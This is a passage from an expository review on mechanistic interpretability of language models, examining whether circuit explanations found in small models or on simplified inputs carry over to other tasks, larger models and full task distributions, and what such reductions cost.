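Sun and Toneva attempted a much more ambitious reduction, from predicting the next token to identifying parts of speech. In their simple task, GPT-2 sees a few labeled words, such as "tree" with "noun" and "run" with "verb", and then has to label a new word. They extracted a circuit for this task and used their congruity score to compare its representations with those GPT-2 produces when predicting tokens in 100 sentences of web text.

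They expected the resemblance to be strongest for tokens that depend more on grammar than on meaning. To test this, they sorted the target tokens into groups and used the score for all tokens together, 0.48, as a baseline.

| Tokens being predicted | Congruity compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Articles | No detectable difference |
| Prepositions | No detectable difference |
| Punctuation in general | Higher, small effect |
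| Opening brackets and quotation marks | Higher, small effect |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, medium effect |
| Punctuation that ends a sentence | Higher, medium effect |

The effect sizes are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The small effects have a d below 0.3, and by convention a medium effect is about 0.5. Cohen's d measures how clearly a group stands out from the baseline, given how much the scores vary, but not how much of the processing the two tasks share.

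The baseline of 0.48 is hard to interpret. In the permutation experiment, even different algorithms that both began by sorting scored well below that on average, yet it is implausible that GPT-2 generally predicts tokens by identifying parts of speech. The baseline is probably high partly because both sets of representations come from the same network. Only the differences between groups of tokens are informative here.

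Sun and Toneva's theorems don't help with this comparison. They concern two models on one shared task, and the bounds include the largest difference between the models' outputs on it. Here the two tasks have different right answers, so that difference can be large, and the bounds then allow the interpretations to be arbitrarily far apart. The experiment can show that GPT-2's representations are more like those for labelling words when it closes a bracket than when it predicts an article, but it can't establish that the two tasks share an interpretation in the sense Sun and Toneva define.

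Closing a bracket may not even involve parts of speech. Sun and Toneva point out that a transformer with a single attention layer can do it simply by making a closing bracket more likely when there is an opening one anywhere earlier in the text. They argue from this that the prediction doesn't require an understanding of meaning, but it doesn't require nouns and verbs either. One could test this directly by disabling the part-of-speech circuit and checking whether GPT-2 gets worse at closing brackets and ending sentences, but not at predicting articles.

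### Shared algorithm or general-purpose parts?

The main evidence against reading overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm comes from a test of this kind. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, a fast scoring method selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half the examples.

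The next step was to remove each circuit and measure the accuracy lost on every task. The specificity gap summarises the result:

gap = (loss on a task when its own circuit is removed) − (average loss on that task when another task's circuit is removed)

Removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing the right one. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another, whereas it would be large if circuits were specific to their tasks.

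The circuits share most of their components, which explains the small gap. With the first scoring method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The 78% for IOI and coloured objects is the same kind of ratio, so the right baseline for it may be nearer 56% than zero. The two scoring methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, so a researcher who used one method for the simple task and the other for the harder one could easily miss a mechanism the tasks share.

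In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs, and one of the three attention heads attended mostly to the start of the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that such MLPs do work that any task needs, such as storing knowledge or turning tokens into a useful form. If so, removing them would hurt performance on every task, but this would not show that any two tasks share an algorithm.

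This criticism applies only partly to the coloured-objects result. Merullo and colleagues compared heads alone, so shared MLPs can't account for the overlap. They also identified what the heads do, found that they act in the same order, and correctly predicted how changing some of them would affect others. They could not have made that prediction from a list of general-purpose parts. The criticism does rule out inferring a shared algorithm from the percentage alone, because heads that copy whatever they attend to, such as the mover heads that also help to name capitals, are useful in many algorithms.

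Circuits made of single MLP neurons were more specific to their task than circuits made of whole components, but less consistent across examples of the same task. Their specificity gap was 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two scoring methods, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples of a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested. A reduction needs parts specific enough to identify a mechanism and consistent enough to describe how the model does the task in general, and neither kind of circuit met both requirements.

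Of the task pairs compared, only the easy and hard sets of science questions had neuron circuits that overlapped noticeably. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* treats this as unsurprising because both sets come from the same benchmark. The overlap is promising for reduction, since the sets are an easier and a harder version of one task. But nobody has interpreted the circuit for the easy questions, so there is no explanation yet to carry over to the hard ones.

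### Do the same tasks belong together in another model?

If related tasks share mechanisms, the same tasks should group together in different models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Patching* with 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They used gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a task. For each of 100 examples per task, they averaged the gradients over five paraphrases so that effects of the exact wording would tend to cancel out. They then found the few directions in the weights that accounted for 95% of what remained. They counted two tasks as similar if their directions were similar in the same heads and MLPs.

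In GPT-2 small, ten of the tasks formed four groups, and IOI and coloured objects each stood alone. The groups were the same in Pythia-160M, except that the task of naming a person's profession, which was grouped with two tasks about gender in GPT-2 small, also stood alone.

To test whether these groups reflect causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted the residual stream to the directions belonging to a chosen set of heads and MLPs. They measured how much this raised the right answer's lead in logits and compared that with the result for random sets of the same size.

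| Tasks | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers (2 tasks) | Two heads raise both, by 0.32 and 0.40 | Five components raise both, by 0.85 and 0.71, but the evidence is weak |
| Subject–verb agreement (3 tasks) | Five components raise all three, by 1.05 to 1.73 | Three components raise all three, by 0.60 to 0.71, no clearer than chance |
| Recalling a country (2 tasks) | One component raises both, by 0.59 and 0.82 | One head raises both, by 0.30 and 0.39 |
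| Gender (3 tasks, or 2 in Pythia) | No set of its own | No set tested |
| IOI | Six heads raise it by 0.67 | Two heads have no effect |

Only the group for recalling countries has clear support in both models. For comparing numbers in Pythia, one of the two increases passed the paper's loosest significance threshold, but with 11 sets and 12 tasks, about six results would pass it by chance. The nine components that seemed to serve every task raised all 12 in GPT-2 small but had almost no reliable effect in Pythia.

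The gender group shows that a group of similar tasks need not have its own mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the most important components for these tasks came from other groups, and two heads for subject–verb agreement raised performance on two of the gender tasks more than on agreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model handles pronouns with components that serve other purposes. If so, the explanation of agreement might cover part of pronoun resolution, which is worth testing.

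The results also complicate the link between IOI and coloured objects. The paper states that the six IOI heads in GPT-2 small affect no other task, but its results table shows that they lower the right answer's lead on coloured objects by 0.53. Neither finding contradicts Merullo and colleagues, who compared the two tasks in GPT-2 medium. Two tasks can also use different directions in the same head, a difference that counting shared heads would miss but comparing directions would detect.

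The recurrence of the groups is less surprising given that some of them contain near-duplicate tasks. The two number tasks differ mainly in whether the numbers are years or prices, and three of the 12 tasks are versions of subject–verb agreement. Two models can also group tasks in the same way but perform them with different mechanisms. GPT-2 small compares numbers mostly with two attention heads, while Pythia-160M uses more heads and an MLP that also helps with agreement. Someone who had explained how GPT-2 small compares years could reasonably expect the explanation to cover prices too, but would have to start again for either task in Pythia.

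## Does an explanation found on simplified inputs hold on the full task?

Researchers who study a single task rarely study all of it. Indirect object identification (IOI) could cover any sentence in which one person gives something to another. The IOI test set in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) has 256 prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, with 106 different names. Applying an explanation from such a set to every sentence of this kind is also a reduction to a simpler task, and each way of simplifying the inputs carries a risk.

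| Simplification | What it makes easier | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Each word has a known position, so researchers can average a head's activity over many prompts | Different methods for different word orders |
| Short inputs | Searches cost less, and there are fewer positions to trace | Methods that work only up to a certain length |
| Small vocabulary | Every answer can be a single token, so researchers can compare two logits | Different handling of rare words, or memorised answers |
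| Only prompts the model gets right | Researchers don't have to separate successes from failures | Why the model fails, and how many right answers are luck |

On hard tasks, many of a model's right answers can be lucky guesses. GPT-2 medium scored about 50% on the coloured-objects task. A model that worked out the answer to a quarter of the prompts and guessed among three colours on the rest would also score 50%, and half of its right answers would be guesses.

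### Repeating both names

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the IOI explanation on altered prompts. According to that explanation, GPT-2 small rules out the repeated name and outputs the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice and the rule leaves no name to output. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times. They compared the full model's logit difference with that of the original 26-head circuit.

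| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the full model on the new prompts, whereas a faithful circuit would only match it, so its answers alone are not good evidence that it generalises. The high scores are a side effect of ablating every path outside the circuit. In the original prompts, only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, which reveals the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but much more to "John" in the isolated circuit.

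Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found had the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110, and faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. They built these circuits by adding paths to the original one, which favours high overlap, but a new round of path patching also pointed to the same heads.

The list of heads therefore generalises better than the algorithm. The algorithm strikes out repeated names, so it gives no answer when both names repeat, yet the model's logit difference of 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1 for the right name. Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how the model chooses. Two S-inhibition heads still attend mostly to the second "John". The model also does better when the recipient's name comes before the giver's, and previous-token head 2.2 responds mainly to whichever name comes first.

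### Different templates, different signals

Name order matters on ordinary IOI prompts too. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each one, they removed contributions from earlier components, largest first, until the head stopped attending to the word in question. They then repeated the process for the earlier heads. They call the removed contributions signals, and each signal is what one component writes in one particular direction.

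The prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters by name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording. A researcher who used a single wording would miss little of the variation in GPT-2 small but much of it in Pythia-160M.

Name-mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name whether it comes first or second, but very different signals direct its attention in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two features match. This can't work when the recipient comes first, and in those prompts the signals are more general cues about parallel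 structure. A study that used only one name order could therefore produce an explanation that fits all its prompts but fails on the other order.

The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test for having a reliable one. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They found a similar pattern across languages in a multilingual model, mGPT, which used the same components but partly different signals for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts.

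### One copying task, 75 circuits

Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the study of IOI templates didn't test whether a circuit from one template works on another, and reports this kind of test on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. For each of these five conditions, they ran three circuit searches, with new data each time, in each of five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

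In Pythia-1.4B, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search itself. These circuits looked specialised because they shared only 37% of their connections and those for rarer words were larger, but two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers took the connections shared by all conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The paper calls this ratio, 97%, transfer efficiency, and it was at least 81% in every model. The researchers also swapped hidden states at the last position between prompts. In the four larger models, swaps between bands changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as swaps within a band.

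The likely reason is redundancy. If either of two routes can carry the copied word, a search that removes connections one at a time can drop one route without harm, but must then keep the other. Small differences in the data can determine which route the search keeps, so two circuits may look different even though the model copies words in the same way. The results directly support the claim that many different circuits are good enough, but they don't prove that the model contains complete, independent routes.

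A transfer test is useful only if it can also detect real differences. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so adding one rule's connections didn't help with the other.

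Whether an explanation holds also depends on whether one evaluates components or connections. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. Under that rule, the connections shared by all conditions seemed to explain almost everything in Pythia-1.4B. When the researchers kept only the selected connections, accuracy fell by 0.85, to about 0.12. Evaluating components can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete, but comparing connections can also mislead, by making one mechanism look like several. The copying study didn't compare signals, which are finer-grained than connections, so it doesn't contradict the result for IOI templates. Word frequency also leaves the copying rule unchanged, whereas name order can change which cues identify the recipient.

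In this study, circuits found on simplified inputs still lost accuracy on the full task. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. When the researchers removed the ten unrelated words, the resulting circuit in Pythia-160M scored 80% on full-length prompts, compared with 92% for a circuit found on those prompts. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, transfer between word-frequency bands was again high, but circuits from common words transferred better in four of five models, so searching on rare words is not always safer.

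### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a way to measure how much a model's processing changes across a task. One divides the task into subtasks, for example by input length. For each subtask s, every connection e gets a score for how much its removal hurts performance:

c_s(e) = average of [loss without e − loss of the full model]

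Sun calls this list of scores a soft circuit, because it ranks all the connections instead of selecting some. In practice, Sun estimates the scores with a version of attribution patching. The similarity K of two soft circuits is their Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the connections in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The stability of a model is then

stability = average of K(c_s, c_t)

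where s and t are subtasks drawn independently, each with the probability that it occurs in the task. If researchers divide the task in several ways, the lowest average counts.

Parity, which Sun uses as a motivating example, shows the idea. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One network could count the 1s at any length. Another could memorise the answers to all 16 strings of length 4 in one place and all 256 strings of length 8 in another. Both would be perfect at these two lengths. Here are invented scores for five connections, A to E:

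| Network | Length | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| One algorithm | 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two memorised tables | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Two memorised tables | 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The algorithm ranks the connections in the same order at both lengths, so K = 1. For the tables, four connections move by three places and one stays where it is:

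K = 1 − 6 × (9 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 9) / (5 × 24) = −0.8

If both lengths are equally likely, half of the draws compare a length with itself, and K is 1 for those draws. The stability is therefore 1 for the algorithm and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 for the tables. The counting method can still work at length 12, but neither table has an entry for that length.

The test can err in both directions. A network might look unstable because it runs one algorithm through different components at each length. Sun acknowledges this but argues that duplicate mechanisms are undesirable anyway, because simpler models tend to generalise better. A network might also store both tables in the same MLP layer. Because Sun treats each MLP layer as a single node, the connections could then rank the same at both lengths, and the test would miss the memorisation.

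Sun's main experiment covers addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. Grouping soft circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for sums where the first number is longer, and one for sums where the second is longer. A model that used a + b = b + a wouldn't need separate families for the last two cases. Accuracy also depended on the order, as the model succeeded 70% of the time when adding a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% with the numbers the other way round. It was right on 48% of sums of two seven-digit numbers, but on only 22% when the first number had six digits, although those sums involve fewer digits.

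These matches support a link between stability and generalisation, but Sun measured both on the same subtasks and describes the link as a correlation. The number of families depends on the correlation threshold, and a threshold of 0.4 puts all subtasks in one family. Differences between circuits can also come from the search that found them, as in the copying study. Running each family's circuit on the other families' sums would help settle whether the methods differ.

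Low stability isn't always a bad sign either. In phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding brackets to logical expressions changed the soft circuits. When the expressions contained only "not", brackets made no difference to the correct answer, but accuracy fell by 40%. When they also contained "and", brackets can change the answer, and accuracy stayed about the same even though the circuits differed. Interpreting a stability score therefore requires knowing which circuit differences the task needs.

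### Widening the inputs

A researcher can start from the simplified set and widen one property at a time, deciding in advance what result would count against the explanation. For IOI, the steps could look like this:

| New inputs | Test | Withdraw the claim for these inputs if |
|---|---|---|
| New and rarer names | Swap hidden states between prompts with old and new names | These swaps have the predicted effect clearly less often than swaps among the old names |
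| Other wordings and name orders | Run each template's circuit on the other templates, keeping only the selected connections | Accuracy falls by more than it does between repeated searches on one template |
| Longer prompts | Compare soft circuits across lengths, then run the short-prompt circuit on long prompts | The soft circuits form separate families and the circuit fails outside its own |
| Both names repeated | Use the algorithm to predict the model's answers | The model does much better or worse than predicted |
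| Prompts the model gets wrong | Run the circuit on them | The circuit usually gets them right |
| Sentences from ordinary text | Ablate the circuit, and compare with random sets of heads | The circuit's removal hurts no more than the random sets do |

The second test needs several searches per template to show how much circuits vary by chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.

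An explanation that fails on more complex inputs can still hold for simpler ones. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small prefers the right name even when both names repeat, so "strike out repeated names" can't be a full account of the task. It may still explain sentences that repeat only one name, and anyone who reuses it should state that limit.

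## What does a reduction save, and what must still be checked on the large model?

A reduction replaces one analysis with several smaller jobs. Researchers have to interpret the small model, test whether the two models share a mechanism, and check the result on the large one. This saves work only if the smaller jobs together take less effort than analyzing the large model directly.

### The cost of direct analysis

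Newer methods have made finding a circuit much faster. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every connection in a model a mask between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets the sender's normal activation when the mask is 1, its activation from a corrupted prompt when the mask is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, keeping the output close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible towards 0. After rounding, the connections with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

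The comparison of this method with two older ones used GPT-2 small, one GPU, and IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each method's circuit kept about 3.4% of the model's connections. The error is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Error | Time, 100,000 examples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (tests connections one by one) | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
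| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give an error of about 0.69, so only the Edge Pruning circuit was useful at this size. With 200 examples, edge attribution patching was the fastest method but the least accurate. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was both the fastest and the most accurate.

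Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million connections, using 32 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found a circuit with 1,041 connections for prompts with instructions and another with 1,464 for prompts with three solved examples. Both came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. But the researchers interpreted only a small region of the circuit and left the rest for future work, because hundreds of connections are still hard for a person to explain.

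More recent figures also suggest that the computing requirements are manageable for models of moderate size. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), edge attribution patching on GPT-2 medium took about a minute per task on one GPU, with 32 examples, although memory was an obstacle to using larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports running a more accurate version of attribution patching on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 80 GB GPU, but a more resource-intensive method, E-ACT, was infeasible for its models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Searching for circuits made of finer parts takes longer. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses features from transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs. Processing 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours on one GPU, or 43 seconds per prompt, and about 48 hours when one of its methods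 kept 800 features.

None of these figures includes the time people spend working out what a circuit does. Sun and Toneva justify reduction to smaller models by saying that mechanistic interpretability takes too much compute on larger ones. For models of up to about 13 billion parameters, though, the larger saving is probably in researchers' time. These figures don't cover frontier models, where the balance could be different.

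### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Sun and Toneva cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, for their claim about how much computation is needed. The results in that paper are for MLPs, with each neuron treated as a separate unit. The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. The difficulty depends on the exact question and on whether the answer must hold for one input or for all inputs.

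| Question | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Polynomial time | Open |

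If a problem is "NP-complete", "NP-hard" or the "co" version of either, no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ is thought to be harder still. A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input by running it, but hard to check on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset but fail on other inputs.

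Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size under any of the five kinds of approximation the paper considers. The paper points out that transformers contain MLPs, so the results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in language models, but the proofs don't directly cover circuits made of whole attention heads.

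There are several reasons why these results don't make circuit discovery hopeless:

- They describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.
- The approximation results concern the size of the circuit. A circuit three times larger than the smallest one may still be useful.
- The problems require the circuit to match the output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs for future work.
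- For a single input, one can translate the search into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

The last question in the table is also easy to answer, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that methods such as ACDC succeed because this is the problem they really solve. The resulting circuits can contain a lot of unnecessary parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a network combines its units by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. A circuit of three of its units computes

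x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁ = x₂

Removing either copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one unit at a time keeps both. Removing both at once would leave only x₂, which is the right answer.

This hardness applies to small models too, so a reduction doesn't avoid it. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible subsets. Researchers therefore rely on approximate methods for both the large and the small model, and a reduction saves work only to the extent that these methods are easier to run, and their results easier to interpret, on the small one.

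### Why claims about small models are cheaper to check

In a small enough model, researchers can prove a claim about every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

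They then interpreted one of the models. Its head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so even in the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the largest number gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

This explanation allows a much shorter proof. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters and the attention formula has a convexity property, a model that is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three distinct numbers each, is also right on the full list. A still shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst case for them. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee.

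| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the proof assumes that any part of the model it doesn't explain takes its most harmful value. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

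This is also a successful case of reuse, since the explanation came from one model but the same proof strategies worked on all 151. The general argument applies to any model with this architecture, so only the calculation has to be redone for a new model. If the explanation doesn't fit the new model, the guarantee is weak, so the researcher can see the problem and isn't falsely confident.

The method has not been applied far beyond this setting. Gross and colleagues tested 604 more models on lists of other lengths, but all their models have one layer and no MLPs. The main obstacle is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately instead of approximating their product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A deeper model has more steps at which this can happen.

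Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that a circuit in a small image classifier never differs from the full network by more than a set amount anywhere in a small region around each test image. This took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, while ordinary sampling took less than a second. But only 10% to 47% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the region. Such software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so researchers have to rely on tests instead of proofs for large language models.

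### When does a reduction pay?

Let S be the cost of interpreting the small model, E the cost of testing whether the two models are equivalent, and V the cost of the checks on the large model. L is the cost of analysing the large model directly, including validation, and p is the probability that the reduction holds. An attempted reduction costs S + E + V. If it fails, researchers still have to do the direct analysis, so the expected cost is

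S + E + V + (1 − p)L

This is less than L when

S + E + V < pL

For n large models, researchers interpret the small one only once, so the condition becomes

S + n(E + V) < npL

In an invented example, S = 20, E = 5, V = 10 and L = 60 days of a researcher's time, and p = 0.5.

| | One large model | Ten large models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the reduction | 20 + 15 = 35 | 20 + 10 × 15 = 170 |
| Expected direct analyses after failures | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 10 × 0.5 × 60 = 300 |
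| Expected total | 65 | 470 |
| Analysing every large model directly | 60 | 600 |

With these numbers, the reduction takes 5 days longer for one model but saves 130 days for ten. It saves time with as few as two models. If someone has already published an interpretation of the small model, S is 0 and the reduction saves time even for one. But if p is 0.25 or lower, it never saves time, because E + V is at least as large as pL for each model.

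Better tools for direct analysis have a similar effect. If L fell to 30 days and nothing else changed, pL would equal E + V, and the reduction could never save enough time to make up for S. In practice, the same tools would also reduce S and V. Automating circuit interpretation would change the calculation most, because a reduction saves the most work there.

E is hard to estimate. Sun and Toneva argue that congruity takes little work to check because it needs only some unimportant components, but their IOI test relied on published circuits. The ten outcomes in the example may also be related. If the large models all come from one family, the reduction may hold for all of them or for none, so it makes sense to try one or two first.

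### False positives

The rule above assumes that researchers notice when a reduction fails. An equivalence test can also pass two models that work differently. If t is the probability that the test passes a pair that shares a mechanism, and f the probability that it passes a pair that doesn't, then after a pass

probability that the reduction holds = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 0.9, this gives:

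| False-positive rate f | If p was 0.5 before the test | If p was 0.2 before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 43% |

The same passing result is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism for two models from different families than for two sizes of Pythia, where earlier evidence already makes one likely. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate of congruity on pretrained language models. The unexpectedly high scores for two pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models may be false positives.

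Checks on the large model can make up for a weak equivalence test. Suppose 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones pass these checks. In the worst case in the table, if an explanation also passed them, the probability that it is correct would rise from 43% to 77%. This assumes that the two kinds of test have independent errors. If both use the same 200 sentences, they may miss the same problem.

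### Checks on the large model

Researchers must first find the components in the large model that carry out each step of the explanation. A circuit predicted from the smaller model may suggest where to look. Researchers can then measure the faithfulness of these components. A low score means that something is missing, and a score well above 1 is also a failure.

Matching the full model's accuracy doesn't show that a circuit gives the same answers. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuit for prompts with solved examples was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25% for the full model, but it gave a different answer on 8.75% of the prompts. Each got some prompts right that the other got wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

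Ablation tests whether the model needs the circuit. Researchers remove the circuit's components from the intact model and compare the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size in the same layers. If the random sets do as much damage, the circuit matters no more than other components in those layers. If removing the circuit damages unrelated tasks equally, the circuit may consist of general-purpose parts. Random sets are a weak control for overlap between circuits, because circuits for unrelated tasks often overlap too. The two CodeLlama circuits share 653 connections, while two random sets of their sizes would share fewer than one on average, but the circuit for another task would be a better comparison.

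If ablation does little damage, the explanation may be wrong or a backup may have taken over. When the list of suspected backups is short, researchers can test every combination. For example, the three name movers and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small have 2,047 possible combinations. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for a given input to an MLP, this kind of check remains feasible even in a large network as long as the list is short.

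Researchers can also record a prediction before testing the large model. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims in the field to be falsifiable and reproducible, and a recorded prediction helps with both. Suppose the explanation from Pythia-160M is that the model detects the repeated name and avoids it. Researchers could predict that in Pythia-2.8B, a second "Mary" will cause many more errors than an extra "John", and record in advance how large the difference must be. If the difference is smaller than that, the prediction fails. The test is more informative when other plausible explanations predict a different result. Almost any account of the task predicts that deleting both names will hurt performance, so confirming that prediction would add little.

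These checks begin with what the small model does, so they can miss mechanisms that only the large model has. To find those, researchers have to search the large model without using the small model's circuit as a guide. They can rank all its components by their effect on the task and look for strong ones with no role in the explanation. In GPT-2 medium, for example, this would identify head 19.1, which matters more than any other head on IOI and doesn't fit the "hedging" role of the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also remove every component in the explanation and its known backups. If the model still does the task, it has another way of doing it. Prompts that only the large model gets right are useful for this search, since the small model's mechanism was not enough for them.

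Such a search can find an extra mechanism but can't prove that none exists. It also takes about as much computation as the first stage of a direct analysis, so V includes much of the work of finding a circuit in the large model. The reduction still saves the work of interpreting that circuit from scratch if the search finds few components that need a new explanation.
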